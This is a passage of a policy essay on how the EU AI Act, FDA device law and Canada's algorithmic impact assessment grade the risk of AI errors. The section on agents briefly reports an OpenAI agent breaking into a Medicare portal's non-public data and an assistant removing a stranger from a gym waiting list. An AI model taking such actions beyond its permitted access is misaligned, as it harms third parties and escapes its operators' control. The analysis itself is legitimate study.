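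The case for chatbots is stronger where a mistake would do less damage. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, lists uses such as explaining medical jargon, summarising test results and preparing questions for an appointment. Most of these help people who already have a doctor, who can correct a misunderstanding. A patient without a doctor may treat a chatbot's summary of a test result as a diagnosis.

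Legal help raises the same problem of comparison. Without a chatbot, some self-represented litigants in Charlotin's database would have had no legal arguments, and others might have found a law library or a free advice service. The database also leaves out everyone whose chatbot gave them a sound argument or led them to drop a hopeless claim, because courts have no reason to record those cases.

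## Who is responsible when a tool is used beyond its stated purpose?

When someone relies on a general chatbot for work where errors have serious consequences, its maker can say it never sold the tool for that, and the user can say nothing prevented it. EU and US law both start with the tool's intended purpose. The rules covered here determine who has to test, document and monitor a tool. Other laws, such as those on negligence and defective products, mostly determine who pays compensation after an injury.

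### Why the provider's description matters so much

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, only a system's intended purpose determines whether it falls under a listed high-risk use. The provider must assess this before selling the system, so what customers later do with it doesn't affect the classification. A program sold for ranking job applicants is high-risk before anyone buys it, while a writing assistant sold only for polishing emails is not, even if thousands of recruiters use it to rank applicants.

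The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose, so misuse alone can't make a system high-risk, even if it is predictable. Providers of high-risk systems must plan for foreseeable misuse, but the writing assistant's provider doesn't have this duty.

This approach lets a company work out its duties in advance without having to answer for every unusual way a customer uses its product. But the harm from an error depends on how people use the output, regardless of what the provider intended. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by a pro-democracy group, quotes the Act's entry on elections, which covers AI systems "intended to be used for influencing" the outcome. A chatbot that gives voters the wrong polling date could also affect the outcome, though presumably no provider would intend it to.

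### Paragraph 12 and the general chatbot

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft would stop providers from avoiding high-risk status by leaving a system's purpose open. It works in three steps:

1. The authorities look at everything the provider has written about the system, including its instructions, contracts, usage policy, advertising and technical documents.
2. If these present the system as useful for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. This applies especially when the system can perform such uses and people can be expected to try them.
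3. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

Predictable use therefore counts against a provider that sets no limits. If a company sells a chatbot for every kind of office work, ranking applicants is part of its purpose rather than misuse. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) calls this effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. The law firm thinks the exclusion may be hard to achieve, because many providers advertise their tools for recruitment, legal research or public sector decisions.

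Anthropic's usage policy allows businesses to screen job candidates with Claude if a qualified person reviews the results. The policy places a condition on a high-risk use rather than excluding it, and under the draft guidelines, requiring human review doesn't take a system out of the high-risk group. On a plain reading, a general office assistant sold on those terms would be high-risk.

An assistant's provider could try to meet the requirements for every listed use the assistant can perform, from marking exams to assessing asylum claims. Each use would need its own tests, because accuracy on one task is weak evidence of accuracy on another. It would be much cheaper to exclude all these uses and stop advertising them, but some customers would keep using the assistant for them.

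Paragraph 12 also does not cover dangerous uses that the Act does not list. A chatbot would not become high-risk under that paragraph just because patients ask it about drug doses.

### Responses to the draft

BSA, an association of business software companies, objects that paragraph 12 goes too far. Its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) argues that this and two related paragraphs would "effectively eliminate the GPAI system category" (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). BSA wants the Commission to take contractual limits into account and to give examples of limits that are consistent enough. It argues that providers may be unable to see or control what customers do, so a customer that chooses a high-risk use should be responsible for it.

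The point about visibility is weaker for chatbots that the provider hosts. OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor what customers send to their models, and a request to rank 300 CVs is much easier to recognise than a missing human review. But BSA is right that the Act treats general-purpose systems as a separate category, and that distinction would matter less if nearly all of them were high-risk.

In its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), ACT, an association of small developers, accepts paragraph 12 but asks for reassurance that when a developer builds a narrow product on someone else's general-purpose model, the authorities will classify the product by its stated purpose, whatever else the model could do. ACT also asks for practical advice on documenting the limits.

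*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) is more positive about the draft. It explains that it was previously unsettled whether a provider's description was enough to avoid high-risk status or whether authorities could look at actual use, and it says the draft provides "much-needed clarity". The draft only partly settles the question, because paragraph 12 is still mainly about what the provider writes. A company that consistently excludes recruitment from its chatbot's stated purpose could apparently avoid high-risk status even if its own records show recruiters using the chatbot every day.

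The draft could still change. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### How a user can become the provider

The European Commission lists three ways a deployer or another third party can take on a provider's duties under Article 25: putting their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

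Suppose a recruiter pastes 300 job applicants' CVs into a general chatbot and asks for a table of each candidate's qualifications and previous jobs. The European Commission's draft treats organising CVs in a searchable database as a narrow procedural task, which can be exempt. If the recruiter then asks which ten candidates look strongest, the draft counts that evaluation as high-risk, even when the recruiter makes the final choice. An applicant could use the same chatbot to tailor a CV to the job, which the draft leaves outside the high-risk group.

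The employer's duties depend largely on how the chatbot company has presented its product.

| How the company presents the chatbot | Already high-risk? | Employer's role | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| For any task, without consistent limits | Yes | Deployer | Meet all the provider's duties |
| Terms exclude recruitment, but adverts promote it | Yes | Deployer | Meet all the provider's duties |
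| For writing only, with no rule against adapting it | No | Probably becomes the provider | Help the employer comply |
| All materials clearly rule out high-risk uses | No | Probably becomes the provider | Possibly nothing for this use |

In the first two cases, the employer has a deployer's lighter duties, which include following the instructions and having competent people oversee the chatbot. The rule on changed purposes doesn't apply, because the chatbot was high-risk from the start.

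In the other two cases, before using the system, the employer would have to manage its risks, prepare technical documentation and show that the rankings are accurate enough. Much of this is impossible without information from the company that made the chatbot. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that under the 2026 amendments the original provider must supply documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. But the provider doesn't have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for a high-risk use. The same statement can therefore make the employer responsible and leave it without the information it needs.

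An employer that buys purpose-built ranking software normally stays a deployer, so Article 25 gives employers a good reason not to use a general chatbot for ranking. The incentive works only if they know about it. A recruiter who casually tries the chatbot probably doesn't know about it, and the employer may not know the recruiter tried it.

It is also unclear whether typing a request changes a system's purpose at all. The Act defines the intended purpose by what the provider has written, which a prompt doesn't change. BSA argues that any high-risk use by a customer is a change of purpose. DLA Piper similarly thinks that users of general-purpose tools define the purpose themselves and may take on provider duties. ACT wants assurance that ordinary configuration and fine-tuning (training a model further on new examples) won't unexpectedly make a deployer the provider. CADE's *CDT Europe calls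 for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports that the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, also asked the Commission to specify when deployers take on provider duties.

BSA's reading seems the most workable for a chatbot whose maker has properly excluded recruitment. If a prompt could never change the chatbot's purpose, nobody would have a provider's duties for the ranking. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and the duties for recruitment tools don't apply until December 2027.

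### Selling a specialised product as a general one

Before the Commission published paragraph 12, a vague description could also help companies with specialised products. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes how a company could make an AI product for schools, where several uses are high-risk, but present it as general-purpose AI with education as one of many uses. The product could reach the same schools and affect pupils in the same way, while the company would have fewer requirements to meet.

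This is their prediction, based on companies' incentives and on how firms have responded to other laws. They cite estimates that put the cost of compliance at up to €400,000 for some systems, and the added development cost at up to 17%. As a precedent, they report that Chrysler designed a 2001 car so that US environmental rules would class it as a light truck, which had easier requirements.

Under paragraph 12, a product advertised for everything, including schools, would be high-risk, so the simplest version of this strategy would fail. But a company could delete every mention of schools, exclude exam marking in its terms and still accept schools as customers. The authorities would then have to show that the company's overall presentation of the product still promoted exam marking.

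### Systems that change after sale

A provider's original assessment can also stop being valid when the system changes. Under the Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, and whoever makes the modification can become its provider.

In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) gives the example of a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease affects mainly older people, so the patients no longer resemble those in the system's original data. The provider retrains the system overnight for about a month and adds measures against age bias. The hospital's own engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't oversee. The system's accuracy stays stable, but its explanations become useless to clinicians, many of whom want a full reassessment. The provider, which has sold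 the system to twelve institutions, insists that it is still the same system.

Ferrario proposes that two versions are the same system only if they have the same function, must meet the same requirements and meet them equally well. By this test, the hospital probably has a new system, unless the provider had planned for the changes. If the test were applied strictly, even a small improvement would create a new system, so regulators would need to decide how much variation to allow. The test also doesn't establish who must carry out the reassessment when the provider and the hospital have both changed the system.

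Ferrario recommends that providers state the intended purpose in testable terms, which would be useful in any case. An inspector can check whether a system sorts adults arriving at an emergency department into two priority levels, but not whether it "supports clinical workflow".

### Agents without a fixed use

An AI agent can take steps that its provider never listed, so even a precisely stated purpose may be a poor guide to what the agent will do. The European Commission's draft covers agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, even if some of those actions would be exempt on their own. But someone must still have intended that purpose.

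Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when it enters use, poses a fairly stable risk afterwards and has a clear division of responsibility among the people behind it. They doubt that agents fit these assumptions. In one of their examples, Claude ran a vending machine. An improved version did much better than the original in Anthropic's offices, but when it was used for the same purpose at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. They conclude that a model's developer can't anticipate every risk that comes from a particular combination of agent, software tools and setting, so risk management has to continue during use.

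In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) express more confidence in the existing framework. In their view, the legal duties that apply to an agent depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. A customer service agent would normally be subject to disclosure duties under the Act, but it could become high-risk if a company used it in credit decisions. They advise providers to start by listing the agent's actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. But they conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply with the Act if its behaviour changes in ways that nobody can trace.

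An inventory would have helped with the assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, because it would have shown that the assistant could change other customers' bookings. It would have helped less with the OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal, because a list of permitted connections would not have included the portal's non-public data. Even a provider that describes all the access it gives an agent may not be able to describe everything the agent could gain access to.

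### The American test for medical devices

US device law also starts with intent. Software can be a medical device under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A chatbot sold for writing, coding and research doesn't become a device just because someone asks it about chest pain. A maker that says nothing about medicine is more likely to stay outside US device law, whereas a provider that sets no limits is presumed under paragraph 12 to intend the listed high-risk uses.

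FDA regulations define a product's intended use as the objective intent of those legally responsible for its labelling. The agency can infer that intent from their claims, the product's design and the circumstances in which they sell it, so the maker's own description doesn't always determine its intended use.

In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to Whoop, whose wearable device estimated users' blood pressure. Whoop considered this a wellness feature and told users it was not a medical device. The FDA replied that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, and that the disclaimer did not outweigh this.

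Wellness claims can still keep a product outside most device rules. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, with no connection to disease, is not legally a device. The FDA generally doesn't apply its device rules to other wellness products if they pose little risk. In January 2026 it extended this policy to some products that estimate blood pressure non-invasively, if the maker offers them only for wellness and meets other conditions. Similarly small differences will probably decide whether device rules apply to a chatbot. Suggesting a regular bedtime is wellness advice, but telling a user that their tiredness probably comes from sleep apnoea, a breathing disorder, looks like a diagnosis.

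ChatGPT Health is a harder case than a general chatbot. OpenAI has said it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but offers it specifically for health questions and lets users in the United States connect their medical records. It will also advise someone whether to go to an emergency department. After the Whoop letter, a disclaimer alone might not outweigh those features. The exemption for decision-support software wouldn't apply, because it covers only software for health professionals.

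It is also unclear how much a company's knowledge of actual use should count in deciding whether its product is a medical device. OpenAI knows that millions of people ask ChatGPT for health advice. If a device is already lawfully on sale, FDA regulations prevent the agency from attributing a new purpose to its maker solely because the maker knows health professionals use it that way. This protection doesn't mention consumers or products that were never devices. The FDA's proposed grid for generative AI leaves the question open. Treating knowledge alone as enough would make almost every popular chatbot a medical device. But if knowledge never counted, a company could knowingly give medical advice to millions of people without device oversight, as long as nothing else about the product showed a medical purpose.

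## Can the cost of an error be judged in advance?

Most of these rules depend on someone judging in advance how much harm a system's errors will do. That judgement can go wrong if two assessors grade the same system differently, if the grades don't match the harm that follows, or if the stakes change once people start using the system.

### How far assessors agree

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, tested that estimate in *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023). It tried to classify 106 systems for business functions such as purchasing, marketing and accounting. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, but could not classify the other 40%, so the high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to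 58%.

Some fields were much easier to classify than others. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, but seven of the ten accounting and finance systems were unclear. The assessors were unsure, for example, whether software with a safety-critical function still counts as a safety component if a backup would prevent harm when the software fails. In terms of the expected-loss formula, they didn't know whether to grade the error cost alone or also allow for the catch rate.

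appliedAI was working from drafts of the Act. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, which holds the results, warns that they don't take account of the exceptions later added in Article 6(3). Some of the 18% might therefore escape high-risk status under the final text.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe repeated the exercise on a larger scale in 2026. For *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a language model classified 2,451 uses of AI by 628 German start-ups, and lawyers and other staff checked the results. They could not classify 69 of the start-ups. Of the other 559, 25.4% had at least one high-risk use, and the institute concluded that the Commission's estimate does not apply to German AI start-ups.

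That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The Commission's estimate covered applications, but the institute classified each company by its riskiest use. The start-ups had about four uses each, so if 7% of all uses were high-risk and spread at random across companies, about 25% of companies would have at least one. But a company's uses tend to be alike, so the share of high-risk uses is probably between 7% and 25%. The institute also ignored the Article 6(3) exceptions, which would lower the figure further.

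The start-ups that the institute could not classify show why a product's description is often not enough to judge its risk. One sold software that predicts how lithium-ion batteries will behave. The software could be high-risk if it performs a safety function, but the company's website didn't make clear whether it does. The institute also found that shift-planning software might be low-risk if it uses predicted customer numbers, but high-risk if it uses individual employees' characteristics.

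In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) turned the Act's rules into an online questionnaire and tested it on people who have to make these decisions at work, 78 employees of a company with over 100,000 staff. Of the 67 who used the final version on their own, 21 had difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those named the question about whether another EU product law requires an independent assessment. In the earlier, observed sessions, several people answered the questions on banned practices by imagining how someone might misuse their system, although the questions were about its intended use. People were more confident when their system had a clear purpose and struggled when it had many functions.

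None of these studies measured agreement directly, because no two assessors independently graded the same systems. The closest evidence is the 63% agreement between clinicians in the psychiatric triage test. Those clinicians had years of training, the full written case, and only four levels of urgency to choose from. People grading a new AI system usually know less about what might go wrong.

### A worked example from Canada

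A scoring system might reduce disagreement by having everyone answer the same questions. Canada's federal government requires one for systems that make or support decisions about its clients, such as people applying for a benefit or a visa. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77.

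Suppose a department plans a program that recommends whether to grant a disability benefit, and its answers produce these scores:

| Area | Maximum | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Project, such as whether it serves disadvantaged groups | 22 | 14 |
| System, such as who developed it | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm, such as whether it can explain its outputs | 15 | 9 |
| Type of decision | 8 | 8 |
| Impact, such as effects on rights, health and income | 52 | 33 |
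| Data, such as whether it uses personal information | 55 | 24 |
| Total | 169 | 96 |

The program's score of 96 is 57% of the possible points, which puts it in Level III. The department can deduct 15% of that score if its safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points, or 62 out of 77. These safeguards include consulting people outside the project, keeping an audit trail and giving applicants a way to appeal. The deduction would lower the score to 81.6, or 48%, and move the program down to Level II.

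The level determines what the department must do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in a version from before the latest amendments, sets these requirements among others:

| Level | Share of points | Expected effects | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | The system | No special approval |
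| II | 26–50% | Probably reversible and short-term | The system | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse and ongoing | A person | The department's most senior official |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and permanent | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Outside experts must also review systems at Levels II to IV, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal controls for AI agents, confirms that a person must still make the final decision at the top two levels.

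In the example, an official must make the final decision about each applicant if the program gets 61 points for safeguards, but the program can decide alone if it gets 62. The harm to someone who wrongly loses a disability benefit is the same in both cases.

The scoring also adds up things that don't substitute for each other. A system with the worst possible answers to all 20 impact questions would get 52 points from them, only 31% of the total, and would need at least 33 more from other areas to rise above Level II. Such a system would probably get many of those points, but the data questions alone are worth more than the impact questions. The expected-loss formula multiplies its terms, so good answers about data can't mask a very high error cost.

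Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option. A department that knows little about its system can therefore get a lower grade than one that has studied the same system carefully. The Secretariat requires a second assessment just before launch, when the department should know more, but effects that nobody has investigated by then still count as small.

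### What published assessments reveal

Canadian departments have to publish their results, and two published assessments show the effect of the deduction. A system assessed by Public Services and Procurement Canada had a raw score of 54 and 37 points for safeguards, which qualified it for the deduction and lowered its score to 46. A system at Canada's immigration department, IRCC (2023), had a raw score of 52 but only 35 points for safeguards. It got no deduction, so it ended with the higher score. Both systems were at Level II with or without the deduction. On the current, longer form, 37 points would be far too few for a deduction.

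A third system helps sort work on employment insurance claims. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give it 30 points and put it at Level I, so it needs no outside review or notice to claimants. That seems reasonable if the system only changes the order in which staff handle files and everyone gets an answer soon. But if the backlog is long, someone whose file is repeatedly put last could wait months for money they need for rent.

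In *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024), the World Privacy Forum, a data and privacy research group, found 22 published assessments and warned that their scores can mislead. Nearly half came from the immigration department, and IT departments often completed the early ones. An IT department can describe an algorithm well but may know little about what happens to a family after a refused visa.

The US government uses a category instead of a score. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 to apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and arrange human oversight. The memorandum lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact,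 but an agency's chief AI officer can decide that a system doesn't meet the definition, or waive some of the safeguards. Two agencies could therefore classify the same software differently, which will sometimes be right because one relies on its output much more than the other.

### How a risk matrix can reverse the order of risks

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a grid of likelihood and severity can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

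Suppose a hospital calls a fault likely if it has at least a 10% chance of happening in a year, and severe if it would cost at least £10,000. A fault is low risk if it is neither likely nor severe, medium risk if it is one of the two, and high risk if it is both.

| Fault | Chance per year | Cost | Rating | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | £9,000 | Low | £810 |
| B | 1% | £12,000 | Medium | £120 |

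The hospital would deal with fault B first, although its expected loss is less than a sixth of fault A's. Moving the boundaries would fix this pair but create the same problem elsewhere. On a graph of likelihood against severity, risks with the same expected loss lie on a curve, while the cells of a matrix are rectangles. Any cell the curve passes through therefore contains risks with larger and smaller expected losses, all with the same rating.

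The problem is worst when frequent faults tend to be mild and severe ones tend to be rare. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, the boundary on each scale is 0.5, and the two values always add up to 0.75. A low-rated fault has both values below 0.5, so its risk, the product of the two, is between 0.125 and 0.141. The risk of a medium-rated fault is never above 0.125. Every low-rated fault is then a larger risk than every medium-rated one. Cox called a matrix in this situation "worse than useless", since the hospital would do better to toss a coin.

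AI errors often follow this kind of pattern, with many small mistakes and a few disastrous ones, though rarely so neatly. More categories would help a little, because each cell would cover a smaller range, but assessors would find it harder to agree on the right cell. The grids for medical software have a similar weakness. The FDA's proposal, for example, combines what software does with the harm from a wrong output, and nobody has shown that a step along one axis equals a step along the other.

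Cox's argument depends on the hospital being able to calculate expected losses. If it knows that a fault has a 9% chance of costing £9,000, it doesn't need a matrix. It usually has no such figures for a new AI system, and a matrix at least makes people write down what they think could happen. However, the colour-coded grid can make their guesses look like measurements.

### What recalls say about the original grades

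If grading worked, the highest-graded systems would, without safeguards, cause the most harm per use. Medical devices are the best test case because regulators have graded them for decades and keep records of recalls, in which a maker corrects or withdraws a faulty product.

Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, examined 113 US recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA thought could involve serious harm or death. Of the recalled devices, 80 (71%) had come through the lighter 510(k) route, 21 (19%) had gone through premarket approval, and 8 were exempt from review. Most of these recalls therefore involved devices that the FDA had treated as moderate risks.

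These figures may count against the grading less than they seem to, because the FDA clears far more devices through the lighter route. If 95 of every 100 reviewed devices took that route and the other 5 needed premarket approval, a device in the strict group would have been about five times as likely to have a grave recall. In that case the grading correctly identified the riskier group, and most of the serious failures came from the lighter group because it was so much larger.

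*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, had 182 recalls in total, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that testing before sale missed problems that soon appeared in use. But almost all the devices were authorised through the 510(k) route, so the study can't show whether a stricter grade would have predicted more recalls.

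Recalls are a poor measure of harm. They depend on someone noticing a fault, and nobody may notice that a program occasionally misses a tumour. Companies that monitor their products closely may have more recalls than careless ones. Recalls can also make an accurate grade look too high. If regulators correctly identify a dangerous device and make its manufacturer test it thoroughly, the device may turn out to be very safe and have few recalls. A proper test would compare injuries per use for devices with different grades but similar safeguards, and regulators don't collect the data for this.

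Grades for government software are even harder to check. In 2022 Canada's ArriveCAN border app wrongly told about 10,000 travellers to quarantine, even though fully vaccinated people were exempt from the 14-day requirement. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reported its investigation in *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023). The government had published an *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for one part of the app, the function that scans proof of vaccination. There is no sign that this function caused the error, so the case is weak evidence of whether the assessment was accurate. But it shows that a grade for one part of a system may not cover the part that fails.

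### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

When the Dutch tax authority wrongly selected a childcare benefit claim for checking, the harm depended mostly on what officials did afterwards. The benefit paid much of a family's childcare costs, and parents had to pay the rest. From 2013 the authority used a risk model to choose which claims its staff should check, and one factor in the score was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality.

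Someone who graded this model in advance might have considered it fairly harmless. It didn't refuse any claims, and the immediate result of a false alarm was that an official looked at the file and perhaps asked for documents. But a false alarm could lead to much worse:

1. The official received the case without an explanation of why the model had selected it, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).
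2. If a parent couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the costs, the tax authority could demand back the whole year's benefit.
3. If officials decided that the parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they refused a normal repayment plan.
4. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019, so an appeal was unlikely to help.

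Suppose a parent had received €12,000 and couldn't document €600 of their own contribution. Under a proportionate rule, they would have repaid €600, but the tax authority could demand the full €12,000. In this example, the repayment rule makes an error by the same model 20 times as expensive. Many families fell deeply into debt, and some lost their homes.

The model was only one cause. Many parents came under suspicion because officials investigating their childcare agency treated all its customers as possible fraudsters. Those families would have suffered even without the model. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) that ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the administrative courts shared the blame, and the government resigned in January 2021.

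But the model itself also did harm, because its use of nationality exposed people without a Dutch passport to more checks, and therefore to a greater chance of a ruinous demand. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality in this system was discriminatory.

The high stakes were foreseeable. The repayment rule existed before anyone built the model, and an assessor who traced all the consequences of a false alarm could have found it. A form that covered only the model's own output would have missed it. Canada's assessment does better because it covers how reversible the decision is and how long its effects last, but it still relies on the department to describe its own procedures honestly. A tax authority that sees its repayment demands as ordinary enforcement may not describe them as a serious harm.

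### Stakes that belong to the organisation

Relins and Birks argue that the stakes of an AI tool arise from the organisation in which its outputs circulate and are not a fixed property of the tool. For example, a supervisor may rely on a routine summary to decide whether a child is at risk. On this view, even a perfect assessor can't grade a general-purpose tool permanently, because its stakes depend on who will read its outputs and what they will do with them.

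They add that many small uses can matter more than one large one. If every officer in a police force uses AI to draft reports and summarise evidence, the tools may gradually shape what the force knows and remembers, even though an audit of each use would find little wrong. For example, suppose a model tends to describe one neighbourhood's residents as aggressive and another's as distressed. Each report may look reasonable on its own, but commanders who read hundreds of them could send more patrols to the first neighbourhood.

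Relins and Birks conclude that the distinction between high and low stakes can give false comfort because it draws attention to a few visible systems. They suggest it may be reasonable to treat all of policing as high-stakes. This would avoid arguments about where to draw the line, but it would also group a program that books meeting rooms with one that assesses threats to life.

This argument is strongest for tools that produce text, because people can copy text into any document and use it for any purpose. It is weaker for a program that reads number plates at a car park. The program has few outputs and few people could use them, so its stakes should be fairly stable. The argument is also weaker for software that controls a drug pump, because the worst outcome is clear from what the pump can physically do.

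Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, makes a broader objection to fixed risk classes. He argues that AI is part of a complex system in which companies, users and regulators keep adapting to each other, so rules change the behaviour they were supposed to classify. Companies may redesign or relabel products to stay out of the strict category, or pass risky functions to their customers. Harm then moves somewhere less visible while compliance appears to improve. He thinks better forms and finer categories won't help because they still treat risk as a property of the product. He recommends that regulators map how the people and organisations involved affect each other, simulate a rule before adopting it, and revise it as they learn.

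Companies do adapt to categories, as Chrysler did when it designed a car to count as a light truck. But Paz presents no measurements, so his paper can't show how much harm moves elsewhere or whether it exceeds the harm that rules prevent. If strict rules for recruitment software prevented 100 wrongful rejections and pushed some employers to general chatbots that caused 30 more, the rules would still have helped. Once the AI Act's recruitment rules start to apply in December 2027, researchers could check whether employers switch to tools outside the high-risk group.

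His argument also applies well beyond AI. Banks and drug companies adapt to regulation too, yet regulators still classify loans and medicines by risk. Paz accepts that fixed categories are defensible where systems are fairly closed and feedback is limited. The practical question is therefore how quickly each category goes out of date. A risk class for a pacemaker may last decades, whereas one for a general-purpose agent may be wrong as soon as a customer connects the agent to a bank account.

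### One model in many organisations

The cost of an error can also rise when other organisations start using the same model. Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 5% of suitable candidates. If a suitable candidate applies to ten employers, a single mistake loses them one interview. If the employers used ten different tools that each made this error independently, the chance that all ten would wrongly reject the candidate would be about 1 in 10 trillion. If they all used the same model and it always judged the candidate in the same way, the chance would be 5%, and the candidate might be shut out of a whole occupation.

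Real employers fall between these extremes. They write different job descriptions and give the model different instructions, which should make its mistakes vary. But buying from another supplier offers only partial protection, because Kim and colleagues found that different models' mistakes overlap.

An employer can't include this in its assessment, because it doesn't know which model its competitors use. Its tool's errors may do more harm as competitors adopt the same model, even if the tool doesn't change. The model's developer can see how many recruitment companies it supplies, but has little reason to tell them that the model's popularity makes its errors worse. Regulators could ask for the figures. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider how widely people use a system before adding a use to the high-risk list, but a provider that assesses its own product has no comparable duty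 to find out what its competitors sell.

Shared errors also make past experience less useful. If 1,000 hospitals use 100 different dosing programs, a fault in one affects about ten hospitals, and the others can learn from it. If they all use one model, an update could introduce the same fault everywhere on the same day. The average number of errors per year might be the same, but with one shared model, regulators could see years of good results before a week in which errors occur at many hospitals at once.

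### Why rough grades can still help

Assessors usually find severity easier to judge than probability, which gives defenders of risk grading a good answer to some of these objections. A pharmacist can say at once that ten times the normal dose of insulin could kill someone, but measuring how often a tool makes that mistake could take hundreds of thousands of tests. This difference is also a practical argument for the severity-first reading of the AI Act.

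But severity alone doesn't separate systems very well. A grader who always assumed the worst would put nearly every system in the top class, which is the problem with reading the EU's Rule 11 literally. Graders still need a rough idea of which chains of events are plausible. In the Dutch case, that meant knowing the repayment rules. The assessor would have needed to talk to someone who handled repayments, but wouldn't have needed statistics.

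A rough grade can also be useful without being accurate, because regulators can't inspect everything. Suppose 50 of 1,000 systems are dangerous and a regulator has time to inspect 100. If it picks them at random, it will find about five of the dangerous ones. Suppose a rough grade then puts 200 systems in a high-risk group, including 30 of the dangerous ones. The grade is often wrong, since 170 systems in the group are harmless and 20 dangerous ones are left out. But if the regulator picks its 100 systems at random from the high-risk group, it will find about 15 dangerous ones instead of five.

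The 20 systems that the classification missed are an example of the false comfort that Relins and Birks describe. If the regulator never looks outside the high-risk group, it won't find them or learn that its categories are wrong. But treating every system as high-stakes wouldn't find them either unless the regulator also got more inspectors. With time for only 100 inspections and no grades to guide it, the regulator would again find only about five. The pause that Relins and Birks recommend for policing would leave fewer systems to inspect, but it would also give up whatever benefits those systems would have brought in the meantime.

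## What can be done when the cost cannot be known in advance?

Any grade given before release will miss some dangerous systems, and people can find new uses for a general-purpose tool after it has been graded. Other approaches depend less on predicting the harm. An organisation can limit the damage a system can do, or monitor it closely once people start using it. The law can make someone pay for mistakes. Regulators and developers can also grade the model itself, or keep general-purpose tools out of some kinds of work.

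### Limiting what an error can do

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent issue refunds without anyone checking them, and one refund in 100 is wrong. Of every 100 wrong refunds, 99 overpay the customer by £20 and one overpays by £50,000 because the agent mistook an order number for an amount. The average error costs about £520, so the expected loss is about £5.20 per refund.

If the payment system rejects any refund above £200, the £50,000 mistake can't happen. The average error then costs about £20, and the expected loss falls to £0.20 per refund. The shop also no longer needs to know how often the agent confuses order numbers with amounts. If *L* is the most that one error can cost, then

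expected loss = *p*(1 − *d*)*c* ≤ *p*(1 − *d*)*L* ≤ *L*

With a £200 refund limit, the shop would lose at most £200 on each refund, even if every one were wrong and nobody noticed. A better model lowers the probability of an error, *p*, and human review raises the probability of catching it, *d*, but someone has to measure both. The limit lowers the cost of an error, *c*, and the shop can test it by trying to refund £201.

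A limit on each action does not limit the number of actions. An agent that issued 10,000 wrong refunds overnight could still cost the shop £2 million, so the shop needs a daily limit as well. It could also hold each payment for a day so that staff can cancel mistakes, though this helps only if they notice them in time.

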